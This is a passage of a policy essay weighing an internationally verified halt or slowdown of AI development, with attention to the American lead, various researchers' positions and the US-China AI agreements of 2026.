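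The lead in models is much shorter than the lead in chips, because better methods make up for missing chips. Westover put the lead in models at several months, similar to MIRI's estimate a year earlier. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with a ninth of the compute could match today's best model in about 15 months without any new chips. At threefold a year, it would take two years. Copying American methods or training on the outputs of American models would shorten the wait, though a halt would leave less to copy.

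The United States could probably stop AI development for a few months while it negotiated without losing its lead in AI, but not for the years that a high-assurance safety case may take. Its advantage in chips would also help it recover if the talks failed, provided that it kept its export controls. A halt with no end date and no agreement would use up its lead.

The American lead also affects the bargaining. Alexander thinks China could accept an enforced tie because it is currently losing, and the AI Futures Project expects a treaty to be harder to reach if the United States falls behind. But a country that is ahead and expects to win has less reason to accept a tie. MIRI's researchers list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of the treaty they propose.

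### Whether to stop now

Everyone in this debate accepts that a halt would have drawbacks. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", or making sure that governments could restrain AI if stronger evidence showed they had to. He points out that anyone who admits restraint might be necessary for survival but refuses to prepare for it is in effect planning to die if it proves necessary. However, he expects international restraint to be difficult. It could let authoritarian governments gain ground, or allow unused improvements to build up during the halt and arrive all at once afterward.

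Lifland would go further and pause before any deal, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If the talks failed, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

Amodei rejects a pause but wants a slower pace. In September he argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are much better to study, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

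Amodei's position is closer to that of people who want a pause if no developer can show that its models are safe enough. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. If evaluators can't confirm it for any company, his definition, read strictly, would require development to stop until they can. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how likely this situation is, since Lifland doesn't expect researchers to know how to align superintelligence within a year or two.

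Leicht opposes a halt for fear of resuming from a worse position. Leicht instead proposes preparing limits on resources, safety tests that developers must pass, and speed limits, then using them in sequence to keep AI from advancing faster than institutions can respond. This avoids an abrupt restart, but development could still stop if no developer passed the safety tests.

The AI Futures Project and MIRI disagree about how long a halt should last. The project calls a long, complete halt Plan S and considers it a serious option, but expects that even a well-run one could collapse within a decade or so. Alexander mentions the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades before the final one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. MIRI's approach is better if a halt can last and more capable systems would be dangerous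 to build. If a halt will end anyway, it is better to use the time to develop and study those systems under supervision.

Historical precedent suggests that a pause is more likely to collapse than to become permanent, which supports Grace's view that the world is unlikely to give up AI forever. Kokotajlo told Semafor that members of his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted to reach the benefits of AI safely. But Alexander notes that a longer delay leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that safe AI might have prevented. He therefore thinks a delay should last decades at most.

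Concentrated power seems a more serious objection than permanent stagnation. Under the draft treaty, two governments would decide who may train large models, and their officials would track researchers and inspect data centres. MIRI's researchers accept that authoritarian governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but a government could still silence researchers in the treaty's name. Any agreement should define forbidden research narrowly and give people an independent court to appeal to, although that would be hard to guarantee in China.

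### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were mismatched, with the US sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

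Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the preceding gap of more than two years remarkable. Before the September talks, the analyst Paul Triolo thought the two sides might at most agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

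After Xi's state visit that month, both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". They contain two commitments:

- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November 2026;
- a communication channel for AI incidents.

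Neither commitment limits what anyone may train, and the published passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The channel could still help in a crisis. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation through it might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Using the channel would also give the two governments some practice at sharing embarrassing information, which any verified halt would require.

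Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he is unlikely to recommend giving up that lead.

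### Other pressure for a deal

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI. The letter is some of the best evidence that people inside the industry want the option to slow down, since many of the signers would lose money and influence if the industry did. But the tools they asked for are closer to the brakes Carlsmith describes than to the treaty MIRI proposes.

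Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced in September that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). The plan, known as the Manchester Compact, calls for people to be able to intervene, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law. If the talks fail, Britain could therefore be left without domestic rules as well.

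Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the compact needs both the United States and China. In early September, a White House official said that Washington would urge G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, also describes American reservations and a very tight timetable. A compact that relies on existing national agencies might avoid the American objection, but independent checks mean little if each country checks only its own companies.

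As of December 2026, a verified international halt is very unlikely in the next year. The US and Chinese governments have accepted that AI incidents can cross borders, but neither has accepted a limit on its own AI development. They could start with modest steps, such as defining a reportable incident, setting a deadline for reports, and letting inspectors test monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country. If these steps worked, the two countries could agree to stop large training runs together if independent evaluators from both sides found that no developer could show adequate safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
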